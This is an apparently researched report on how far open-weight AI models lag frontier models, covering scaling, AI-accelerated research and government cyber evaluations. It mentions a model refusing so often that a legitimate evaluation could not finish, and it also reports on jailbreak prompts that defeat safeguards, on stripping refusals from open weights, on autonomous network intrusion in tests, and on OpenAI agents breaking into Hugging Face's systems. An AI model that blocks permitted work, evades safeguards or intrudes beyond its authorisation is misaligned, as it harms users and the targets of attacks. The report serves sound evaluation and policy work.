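The gap peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the leader's spending advantage keeps growing. By the twentieth year, the leader's budget is about the size of the world economy, so the growth in spending has to stop well before then. According to Gundlach and colleagues, stopping that growth after five years makes little difference to the gap.

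The date of the peak depends on the assumptions. With an older scaling law, it comes after about ten years. Progress in algorithms may also be slower than 2.8-fold a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better recipes 3.7 times. If those gains multiply, efficiency rose about 1.9-fold a year, which would move the peak from 3.3 years to 4.3.

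The evidence from real models is mixed. In 2025, Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens with the best models at any price. The difference in test scores had shrunk quickly, which is good for people who rent models. For people who train them, the data were inconclusive, though the gap looked constant or even growing.

The lag in time can also grow while the gap in loss shrinks. By the same equations, the meek developer in year 10 reaches a level that the leader passed 4.8 years earlier, and this lag grows by almost half a year every year. Even when the gap in loss is small, an ideal observer could tell the two models apart from a short text. An observer who accepted a 5% chance of error would need about 13 tokens to tell which model predicts better when the gap is at its peak, and still only about 220 in year 20.

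The most serious objection to the meek-models paper is in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which all three meek-models researchers co-wrote. It proves that the gap between the meek developer and the leader must eventually close on any measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score. On a measure without an upper limit, the gap normally closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Ability measured on a scale like the Epoch index grows faster than that, roughly with the logarithm of compute, so on that scale the gap would grow for ever.

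Two models can converge on one measure while diverging on another. Suppose a follower makes a mistake on 1% of steps and a leader on 0.1%. The follower completes a ten-step task 90% of the time and the leader 99%. At a 50% success rate, the follower can handle tasks of up to 69 steps and the leader 693. Later, the follower's error rate falls to 0.1% and the leader's to 0.001%. They now complete the ten-step task 99% and 99.99% of the time, so the gap has shrunk from 9 percentage points to 1. But at a 50% success rate, the leader can now handle tasks of about 69,000 steps, which is 100 times as long as the follower's, up from 10 times. If error rates keep falling this way, the choice of model will soon matter little for checking a short piece of code, but it will matter more each year for a month of unattended work.

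Gundlach and colleagues recognized part of this problem. Their equations describe learning to predict a fixed body of human text, and the researchers were unsure whether the result holds for models that are trained by reinforcement learning or compete against each other. Most of the recent gains in agents come from reinforcement learning.

### The lag holds because followers copy what leaders invent

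*Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, February 2026) estimated that open-weight models lagged the best closed models by about six months, and described the lag as "holding steady". Lambert thought a lag of six to nine months was by far the most likely future. He argued that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, and that by the time open-weight models can do those tasks, customers who want the best model have moved on to harder ones.

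Cloutier and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which a leading lab finds something new and jumps ahead, and the others then work out what it did. On their composite scale, Llama 2 trailed GPT-3.5 Turbo by 36 points in the first era. The gap reopened in the next era but was smaller, with DeepSeek R1 coming out 12 points behind.

Lambert was surprised that open-weight developers stayed so close with so much less money, and wondered whether the logarithmic return to compute explained it. The growth rates in the meek-models paper allow a rough check. If leader and follower both increase their effective compute 14-fold a year, and the follower has a tenth as much, the follower reaches each level 10.5 months later (ln 10 / ln 14 = 0.87 years). If distillation in effect cuts the leader's advantage from tenfold to 3.3-fold, the lag is 5.5 months.

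That is close to the observed lag, but partly by luck, since the growth rates are old and the saving from distillation is a guess. The relationship between compute and lag is more reliable than the number. If the ratio of leaders' compute to followers' stays constant, so does the lag. A steady lag therefore needs no special explanation as long as followers' budgets grow as fast as leaders'.

The calculation also implies that the lag would roughly double without distillation. Epoch AI points out that leading labs could keep their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers, which would leave followers with weaker models to distill from. If distillation already matters less than it did, as Lambert thinks, losing it would set followers back less, but they would need more compute for their own training. The steady lag depends on a balance between several forces, so the fact that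 it has lasted three years is weak evidence that it will last a fourth.

### The gap widens with compute

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper and more efficient training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the ImageNet test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance each year. The richest developers benefit from this too, so they still reach new levels of performance first.

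For example, suppose ability rises by 10 points whenever effective compute rises tenfold, and a lab with $1 billion can build a 90-point model. Models gain some new skill, such as breaking into well-defended networks, at 100 points. In each stage, hardware and algorithms together become ten times as efficient.

| Stage | Cost of reaching 100 points | Lab with $10 million | Lab with $100 million | Lab with $1 billion | Lab that starts with $1 billion and raises its budget tenfold each stage |
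|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | 70 | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| 1 | $1 billion | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 |
| 2 | $100 million | 90 | 100 | 110 | 130 |
| 3 | $10 million | 100 | 110 | 120 | 150 |

The cost of reaching 100 points falls from $10 billion to $10 million, by which time even the poorest lab has the new ability. This is the access effect. The performance effect is the rise in every lab's score. The gaps between labs with fixed budgets stay the same. Only the lab whose budget keeps growing increases its lead, from 10 points over the $100 million lab to 40. So on this scale, a compute advantage has to grow to widen the gap.

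It is uncertain whether the gap between American and Chinese labs is growing. Epoch AI guessed in April 2026 that the overall compute gap had not changed much, and thought this was why the capability gap had not changed much either. It thought the compute gap could grow over the next two or three years, because American companies were building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls limited what Chinese companies could buy. Tang Jie of Z.ai had said that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening.

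In November, Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. This 14-fold difference is between two data centres and doesn't measure the gap between countries or labs. Chinese companies can spread a workload over several sites or rent chips abroad.

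Even if the 14-fold figure applied to the labs themselves, going from a tenfold to a 14-fold shortage would add less than two months to the lag at the growth rates used above. Adding a full year would take a 140-fold shortage.

Under the compute account, two things can make the effect larger. Leaders can keep their better methods and data secret, so that followers' efficiency improves more slowly. Some methods also work better at large scale, so a lab with more compute gets more from the same published idea. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that many innovations seem to work this way. In an example with invented numbers, he describes a design that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient but might make a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient.

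So far, though, compute has not widened the gap as some people expected. In July, after the release of Kimi K3, Lambert said he had expected the rising cost of training to pull closed models further ahead, but that the opposite seemed to be happening. Lambert and Brand discuss several possible reasons in *Open models recap*. It may cost less to follow than to lead. Chinese labs have teams of 200 to 300 people who concentrate on one model, and they serve few customers, which leaves more of their chips free for training. They may also have many more chips than a year ago, from domestic factories, smuggling and data centres in countries such as Malaysia.

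If Chinese labs kept up by using compute better, compute matters less than Pilz and colleagues' argument suggests. If they kept up by getting more of it, compute matters as much as ever, and some of it got past the export controls.

### The gap widens because AI speeds up the leaders' research

A leading lab can use its best models to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods. If those models are better than any its rivals can use, its research speeds up more than theirs, which gives it still better models. The gap could then widen even if no lab's share of compute changed. If the leader's pace doubled from 15 to 30 points a year while a follower's stayed at 15, an 8-point gap would grow to 23 points in a year.

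The most direct evidence comes from an investigation of Anthropic by the evaluator METR. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the investigation, summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She reports that Anthropic's capabilities improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. METR's investigators thought that AI was probably most of the reason the faster pace had continued. Their reasoning is redacted, as is most of the evidence they found most informative.

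Cotra shows that doubling the overall pace of progress takes much more than doubling research labour. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so their growth rates add. If each supplied half of past growth and training compute keeps growing at the same rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Research also needs compute for experiments. If progress depends on the square root of labour and the square root of experimental compute, tripling its speed with the same experimental compute takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range for the increase in labour is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

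OpenAI's evidence is about pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well the company's base models, before post-training, predict text they have not seen. The measure is log-perplexity, the average of −ln q, where q is the probability a model gave to each token that came next. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The typical probability of the right token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

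Most of that improvement is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data, which come from the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If the scaling law had stayed fixed and compute had grown steadily, the improvement should have slowed.

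This does not yet show a widening lead, because nobody has the same measurements for OpenAI's rivals. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it falls too. If both labs sped up equally, neither gained on the other. The values of the two curves are not comparable, though, because labs use different data and tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens).

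Pretraining loss also leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That 22-point gap is larger than the gap between first and last among the five leading American labs in August. Similarly, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improve over time, at about half the pace of the open-weight frontier. A follower that falls behind in pretraining could therefore make up some of the difference in later training.

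The cause of the acceleration is also uncertain. The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. The acceleration would then be a one-off recovery that could be explained without automated AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart, which fits that explanation. He doubts the suggestion that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but does not rule it out because OpenAI's test set is small.

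Anthropic's doubling has a rival explanation too. In November 2026, another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist (2024), pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speed-up, which came with reasoning models. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. On this view, Anthropic was catching up, and its acceleration narrowed the gap between the top two labs.

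METR's investigators had access to evidence that nostalgebraist did not, so their judgement deserves some weight. Even if they are right, rivals can use the leaders' released models for research, so the leaders keep to themselves only the extra benefit of their unreleased models. Compute could also become the bottleneck. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of experiments would prevent any speed-up, but that the shortage could still limit progress later. If it does, the lab with the most compute would benefit most, and the two arguments for a widening gap would be hard to separate.

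### What would tell the four apart

A fall in the average gap on public benchmarks says little, because all four forecasts allow for it when tests are near their ceiling. More specific observations are better evidence:

| Observation | Forecast it would support | Second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps shrink on hard, open-ended work as well as on tests near their ceiling | Gap closes | Not so far |
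| The lag in months stays level over several rounds of releases | Lag holds | Roughly |
| The lag grows when the compute ratio grows, and the labs with the most compute lead | Gap widens with compute | Not so far |
| Leaders pull away from rivals with similar compute | Gap widens through AI research | Not among released models |

The evidence best fits a steady lag. Kimi K3 was about five months behind on the Epoch index in July, and estimates on various indexes since then have been three to four months. The indexes differ too much to show that the lag is shrinking, but there is no sign that it has grown.

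The forecast that the gap will close fits the results on web pages and office work, where Kimi K3 nearly matched or beat the best closed models. It doesn't fit the results on very hard mathematics, where the best closed models solved more than twice as many problems. OpenAI's loss record doesn't support the forecast either. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the record as confirmation that pretraining still brings gains. Returns to each unit of compute may still be diminishing, but the leading labs have so far found enough compute and new methods to make up for it.

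The ranking of the leading labs doesn't follow compute closely. SpaceX owns the world's largest AI data centre, yet its AI company, xAI, was more than 6 points behind the leader in August. But a company may not use all of a data centre to train one model, and much of the newest capacity has probably not yet produced a released model. The compute forecast is therefore still largely untested, rather than refuted. Growth in the lag in 2027, when models from the new American data centres come out, would support the forecast, while an unchanged lag would count against it.

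A runaway lead from AI research would also look different from what happened in the autumn, when Google rose from seventh place to first in under eight weeks and then fell back to third. But such a lead would appear first in unreleased models, so released models are a late and unreliable test of it. Anyone with a base model's weights can measure its loss, so OpenAI could provide an earlier test by running each year's open-weight base models on the same private code as its own and publishing the results together. Measuring loss per character instead of per token would make models with different tokenizers comparable. If the open-weight curve did not bend downward in 2026 as OpenAI's did, that would be the first direct evidence that the leaders are pulling away in pretraining.

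## How long a dangerous capability stays behind safeguards

The lag between closed and open-weight models matters for safety because it gives people time to prepare. While only closed models have a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a company's network, their developers can screen requests, monitor accounts, ban customers and withdraw the model. None of these safeguards works on a copy someone has downloaded. The preparation window is the time between the first closed model with such an ability and the first open-weight model with it. Evaluators have measured hacking better than any other dangerous ability, and most recent estimates of the lag in hacking are between four and seven months.

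People can sometimes get past the safeguards on closed models while a dangerous capability is still available only in those models. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into forbidden help with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the time, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, a person who made ten attempts would still have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. But OpenAI can see those attempts, and it sets stricter limits for accounts it considers risky. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of prompts that defeat the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro across many kinds of request. The two companies can patch those models now that the weaknesses have been found, but nobody can patch every downloaded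 copy of an open-weight model.

### The adaptation buffer

The idea of preparing for a capability to spread is older than the measurements. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argued that controlling who develops and receives AI gets harder as the number of developers grows, and also blocks good uses along with bad ones. It recommended that societies also reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread.

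The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do. Her argument starts from the access effect, Pilz and colleagues' term for the way any fixed level of ability gets cheaper to reproduce. A novice needs only a fixed level of ability to attack a power grid, so a permanent ban on access would have to cover more and smaller computers every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

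Toner's buffer can start before any model has the dangerous capability, as soon as people can clearly see it coming. She would therefore use better forecasts to start the buffer earlier and modest delays to open release to end it later. During the buffer, governments could train the operators of critical infrastructure, pay for defensive tools built on the best models, and plan for recovery after a major attack.

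She also says this could fail if several threats arrive at once, if defences take longer to build than the buffer lasts, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. She does not extend the argument to AI systems that escape human control, because societies have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than people.

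### Estimates for hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published its first estimate of how far leading open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

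AISI used two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Of these, 18 suit a technical person who knows little about security, and 8 normally need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. The second kind simulates an attack on a company network. In the main simulation, called The Last Ones, the attacker starts with some access to the network and must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs.

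| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| AISI, simulated network | DeepSeek V4 Pro | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |
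| CAISI, several benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 | not named | 6 to 7 months |

The headline range applies to the best open-weight model of the time, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, since DeepSeek V4 Pro was further behind on the network. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

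The estimates are close, although the evaluators used different tests. CAISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind in hacking but six months behind overall, so the model was not unusually weak at hacking in June. Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months, published in October, is for Z.ai's next model. Epoch's index differs from AISI's tests, so the two results don't show that the lag grew over the summer.

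The measured lag depends on which skill is tested. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 level with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities. After discovering a vulnerability, an attacker still has to write an exploit, a program that uses it to make a computer do something it shouldn't. On ExploitBench, which tests this skill, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21%, Claude Opus 4.8 38%, GPT-5.5 41% and Claude Mythos Preview 57%.

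Open-weight models are also cheaper to use. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 71 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one Opus run. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28. AISI based these figures on the developers' list prices. It did not tune its set-up for the open-weight models, so its estimate of the lag is probably slightly too long.

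### Kimi K3 on exploits and on a network

A month after GLM-5.2 came out, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. It was clearly better than GLM-5.2 and still far behind the American models, which the two agencies tested with their filters switched off:

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chose | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
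| Steps completed on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The ExploitBench score of 32.2% does not mean that Kimi K3 broke a third of its targets. The benchmark uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and gives partial credit for each stage of an exploit, beginning with reaching the faulty code and crashing it. The last stage, running any code the attacker chooses, is the one that gives an attacker control of the target. Kimi K3 never got that far. (GLM-5.2 scored 21% in CAISI's own evaluation and 24% in the joint one, so differences of a few points between evaluations mean little.)

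On the simulated network, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one run out of ten, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. Kimi K3's rate would be poor reliability for a product, but an attacker may need to succeed only once. If the true rate is 10%, ten runs give a 65% chance of at least one success. The true rate is uncertain after so few runs, and an attack on a real company might be harder because failed runs could alert the security team. The simulated network has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its designers deliberately included.

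The result was starker on FrontierCyber, a test in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, reports that Kimi K3 had no verified success. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on about one challenge in six. We can't estimate a time lag from a score of zero, because it shows only that Kimi K3 is below the lowest level the test can measure. Irregular did find Kimi K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks.

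### What open-weight models refuse to do

Developers can train open-weight models to refuse dangerous requests, but CAISI's results show that this training covers little beyond openly criminal requests. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests that CAISI wrote with an explicit criminal purpose, but none of ten ExploitBench tasks that required a working exploit and didn't mention a crime. According to The Next Web, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 also refused none of a wider set of hacking and biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

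Other open-weight models, including Kimi K3, behaved similarly. AISI reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task but that the refusals did not interfere with testing.

All these tests used the models as their developers released them. Anyone with the weights can remove trained refusals, so better refusals would discourage casual misuse but wouldn't stop a determined attacker. This is why the evaluators put so much emphasis on when the weights are released.

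*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai, an open-weight developer, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking skills. OpenAI and Anthropic permanently restrict their most capable hacking models by requiring organisations to register before using them. Z.ai's delay was temporary, so it kept the capability behind safeguards only slightly longer.

### Each jump starts a new window

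If the lag is four to seven months, the world has that long to prepare each time a closed model gains a new dangerous ability. Defences that were enough for earlier abilities may not be enough for the new one.

At least two closed models completed The Last Ones, a simulated network, in 2026. The first was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called it a step up in a field that was already improving quickly. GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it completed the network in two of ten runs and solved 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Convergence among the closed labs therefore matters here too, because Anthropic could decide who used Mythos Preview but not who used GPT-5.5.

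AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company network that has been through a security review, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models broke into it without human help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

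The result has limits. AISI disabled the models' hacking safeguards, so people using the public versions should not be able to do the same. Zero Energy also had no security team watching it, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models a head start. But the improvement also appears in other tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that success on FrontierCyber's hard challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra, though neither model solved any challenges in the top tier.

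Before the release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra met its "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model meets that threshold if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them with no human involved. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the Zero Energy result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

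### When open-weight models might match these abilities

Adding four to seven months to the date of each jump gives a rough forecast:

| Ability | First closed model | Open-weight model expected |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking at the level of Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | August to November 2026 |
| Breaking into Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra, in use by September 2026 | January to April 2027 |

By this calculation, much of the second window had passed when AISI published its result on 1 December, and between one and five months were left. The window also opened earlier than the table shows, because OpenAI had the model before its customers did.

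The first row can be partly checked. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Kimi K3 can occasionally complete The Last Ones. By that standard, the forecast was slightly too long. But Kimi K3 was well short of Mythos Preview on exploits. Z.ai itself expected to need more time, as LatestLY reported in June that the company was aiming for Mythos-class ability by early 2027, at least nine months after Mythos Preview.

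AISI warns that its estimate does not predict how quickly open-weight models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI measured the lag against closed models released up to February 2026, when progress was fast but fairly regular. For example, if both kinds of model improve by one point a month and open-weight models are five months behind, the gap is 5 points. If a closed model then gains six extra points in a single release, the gap grows to 11 points, and open-weight models improving at the same rate need 11 months to reach the new level instead of five. Safeguards that block the distillation of hacking skills could slow open-weight models a little further.

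Open-weight models could also catch up sooner than the table suggests. GLM-5.3 came out in August, two months after GLM-5.2, and the two share a base model, according to Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*. Extra post-training alone more than doubled the scores on exploit tests, and Z.ai says hacking skill grew faster than the company had expected. Only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher in Z.ai's comparison on ExploitBench, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai chose which models to include, so the ranking calls for some caution. Extra post-training is close to the technique Toner worried about. If it can add this much, some models people have already downloaded may be capable of more than their current scores show.

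Evaluators' limits on compute add to the uncertainty. AISI has found that agents solve harder tasks when given more compute, and that the frontier then seems to advance at a different rate.

For hacking skills that improve gradually, four to seven months behind safeguards is a reasonable planning assumption. For a sudden jump, the range should be wider, perhaps three months to a year. Defenders should plan for the short end because being ready too early does them less harm than being ready too late.

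### How defenders have used the time

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was among the first organisations to use Mythos Preview. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes part of the increase to the organisation's improved methods for directing models and filtering out false alarms. An organisation without such methods would probably have gained less from the same model.

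Fixing a flaw can also help attackers, because the fix shows them where the flaw was. Firefox's fixes become public before users receive the update that contains them. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits required only one click from the victim. For flaws that defenders have already found, the time that matters is therefore the delay between publishing a fix and installing it, which a long preparation window does not shorten.

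The number of software fixes rose before the number of attacks. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted in September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that the agency said attacks had become cheaper largely because of freely available hacking software, used with cheap open-weight models or with access bought from illegal resellers.

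The timing fits the forecast that Mythos-level hacking would spread between August and November, but the NCSC's description does not, because the agency said attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that gave them no new capability. Open-weight models seem to be making ordinary attacks cheaper and more frequent, which older models can also do. Because of the resellers, some criminals don't have to wait for open weights.

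### Biology

There is much less evidence on biology than on hacking. SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and hacking tasks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than other Chinese models. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so its result measures how readily the model answers rather than how capable it is. Neither finding is comparable to AISI's work on hacking, which applied similar tests to open and closed models over more than a year.

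In biology, developers have one safeguard that could survive the release of a model's weights. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In October, AISI reported that this was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo it.

Even if the window is measured well, it might be too short to prepare for biological threats. A software company can fix a flaw in days or weeks. The defences that Toner lists against engineered diseases include broader vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment, disease monitoring and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Most of these take years to build, so people would have to start well before any model had the dangerous capability. Toner thinks it is already time to start for known pathogens, because OpenAI warned that its models were close to giving novices meaningful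 help in making them.

### The case for open-weight models in defence

Open-weight models also help defenders. A hospital or bank can run one on its own computers without sending confidential data to anyone, adapt it to its systems, and rely on it because no company can change or withdraw it. Researchers can study its weights to make AI safer. AISI lists these benefits alongside the risks. According to Axios, Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

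The best-known example is Hugging Face, the platform where most developers share open-weight models. It used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Safeguards on closed models may also obstruct defenders, who have to read and test exploits to block them. Claude Opus 4.7's refusals kept SaferAI from finishing a legitimate evaluation, and they might also delay a security team during an attack.

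Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated and thinks developers should not release dangerous capabilities openly, because attackers can adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital needs longer. If a model's weights are open, both get it on the same day, but the gang will usually be ready to use it first. Hugging Face is also an unusual victim because its staff knows how to run a large model in an emergency.

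Approved access to closed models could give defenders much of the same help before attackers get it, as it did for Mozilla. But some organisations can't share their data, or may be refused access by a foreign company, and an open-weight model may be the only strong one they can use. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) suggests deciding model by model, and opening the weights only when there is credible evidence that people can manage the risks. For hacking, that evidence could include how many organisations have installed the fixes that closed models made possible. A developer could then hold back the weights until enough organisations had done so, instead of for a fixed number of weeks.

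## The argument that risk moves from training to use

If rivals soon match every new model, and people can download something similar a few months later, it may seem pointless to concentrate safety work on how one company trains its model. The argument for working on use instead has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many developers reach any given capability within months of one another.
2. Among equally capable models, harm depends on the scaffold, the permissions people give the model and the number of users.
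3. One careful developer's training therefore no longer limits what exists.
4. So safety work should shift from training to systems and use.

The first premise is roughly right for released models. In August 2026 the five leading American labs were within about six months of one another, and most estimates put open-weight models two to ten months behind. The premise is weakest for very hard mathematics and for sudden jumps in hacking ability. The second and third premises have bigger problems.

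### Where the argument comes from

The best case for the second premise doesn't depend on convergence. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) criticised the assumption that a model is safe or unsafe in itself, which they thought the AI community rarely stated because it seemed so obvious. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email is usually an ordinary email with a harmful link or attachment. The model that writes the text doesn't see what is behind the link, so it could avoid helping with phishing only by refusing to write emails. An email filter or a browser can check the link.

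Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that several popular safety measures have limited value. These include attacking a model before release to find its weaknesses, repairing its trained refusals, restricting open models, and regulating models above a threshold of training compute, such as 10²⁶ operations. They would put most defences against misuse outside the model.

McDermid, Jia and Habli's *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) explains that traditional safety engineering already assesses a system in the setting where people will use it. For a self-driving car, that setting includes road layout, speed limits and weather. The paper calls this "downstream" safety and contrasts it with "upstream" work on whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

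Narayanan and Kapoor widened their case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, so it can still transform society. In their view, its effects arrive only as fast as people and organisations adopt it, and a capable system is dangerous only if someone gives it the power to act. They recommend making society more resilient, and they doubt that governments can keep capable models from spreading. Convergence supports that doubt, because a capability is harder to contain when ten companies have it than when one does.

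Both works have critics. Cullen (2024) replied in *ai safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the place where people use it, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. Phishing suits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument because the harm lies in something the model can't see. But instructions for a chemical weapon are harmful in themselves, so the model is a sensible place to block them. *ai is not normal technology* accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. It adds that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct for other reasons.

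### Differences in risk and the level of risk

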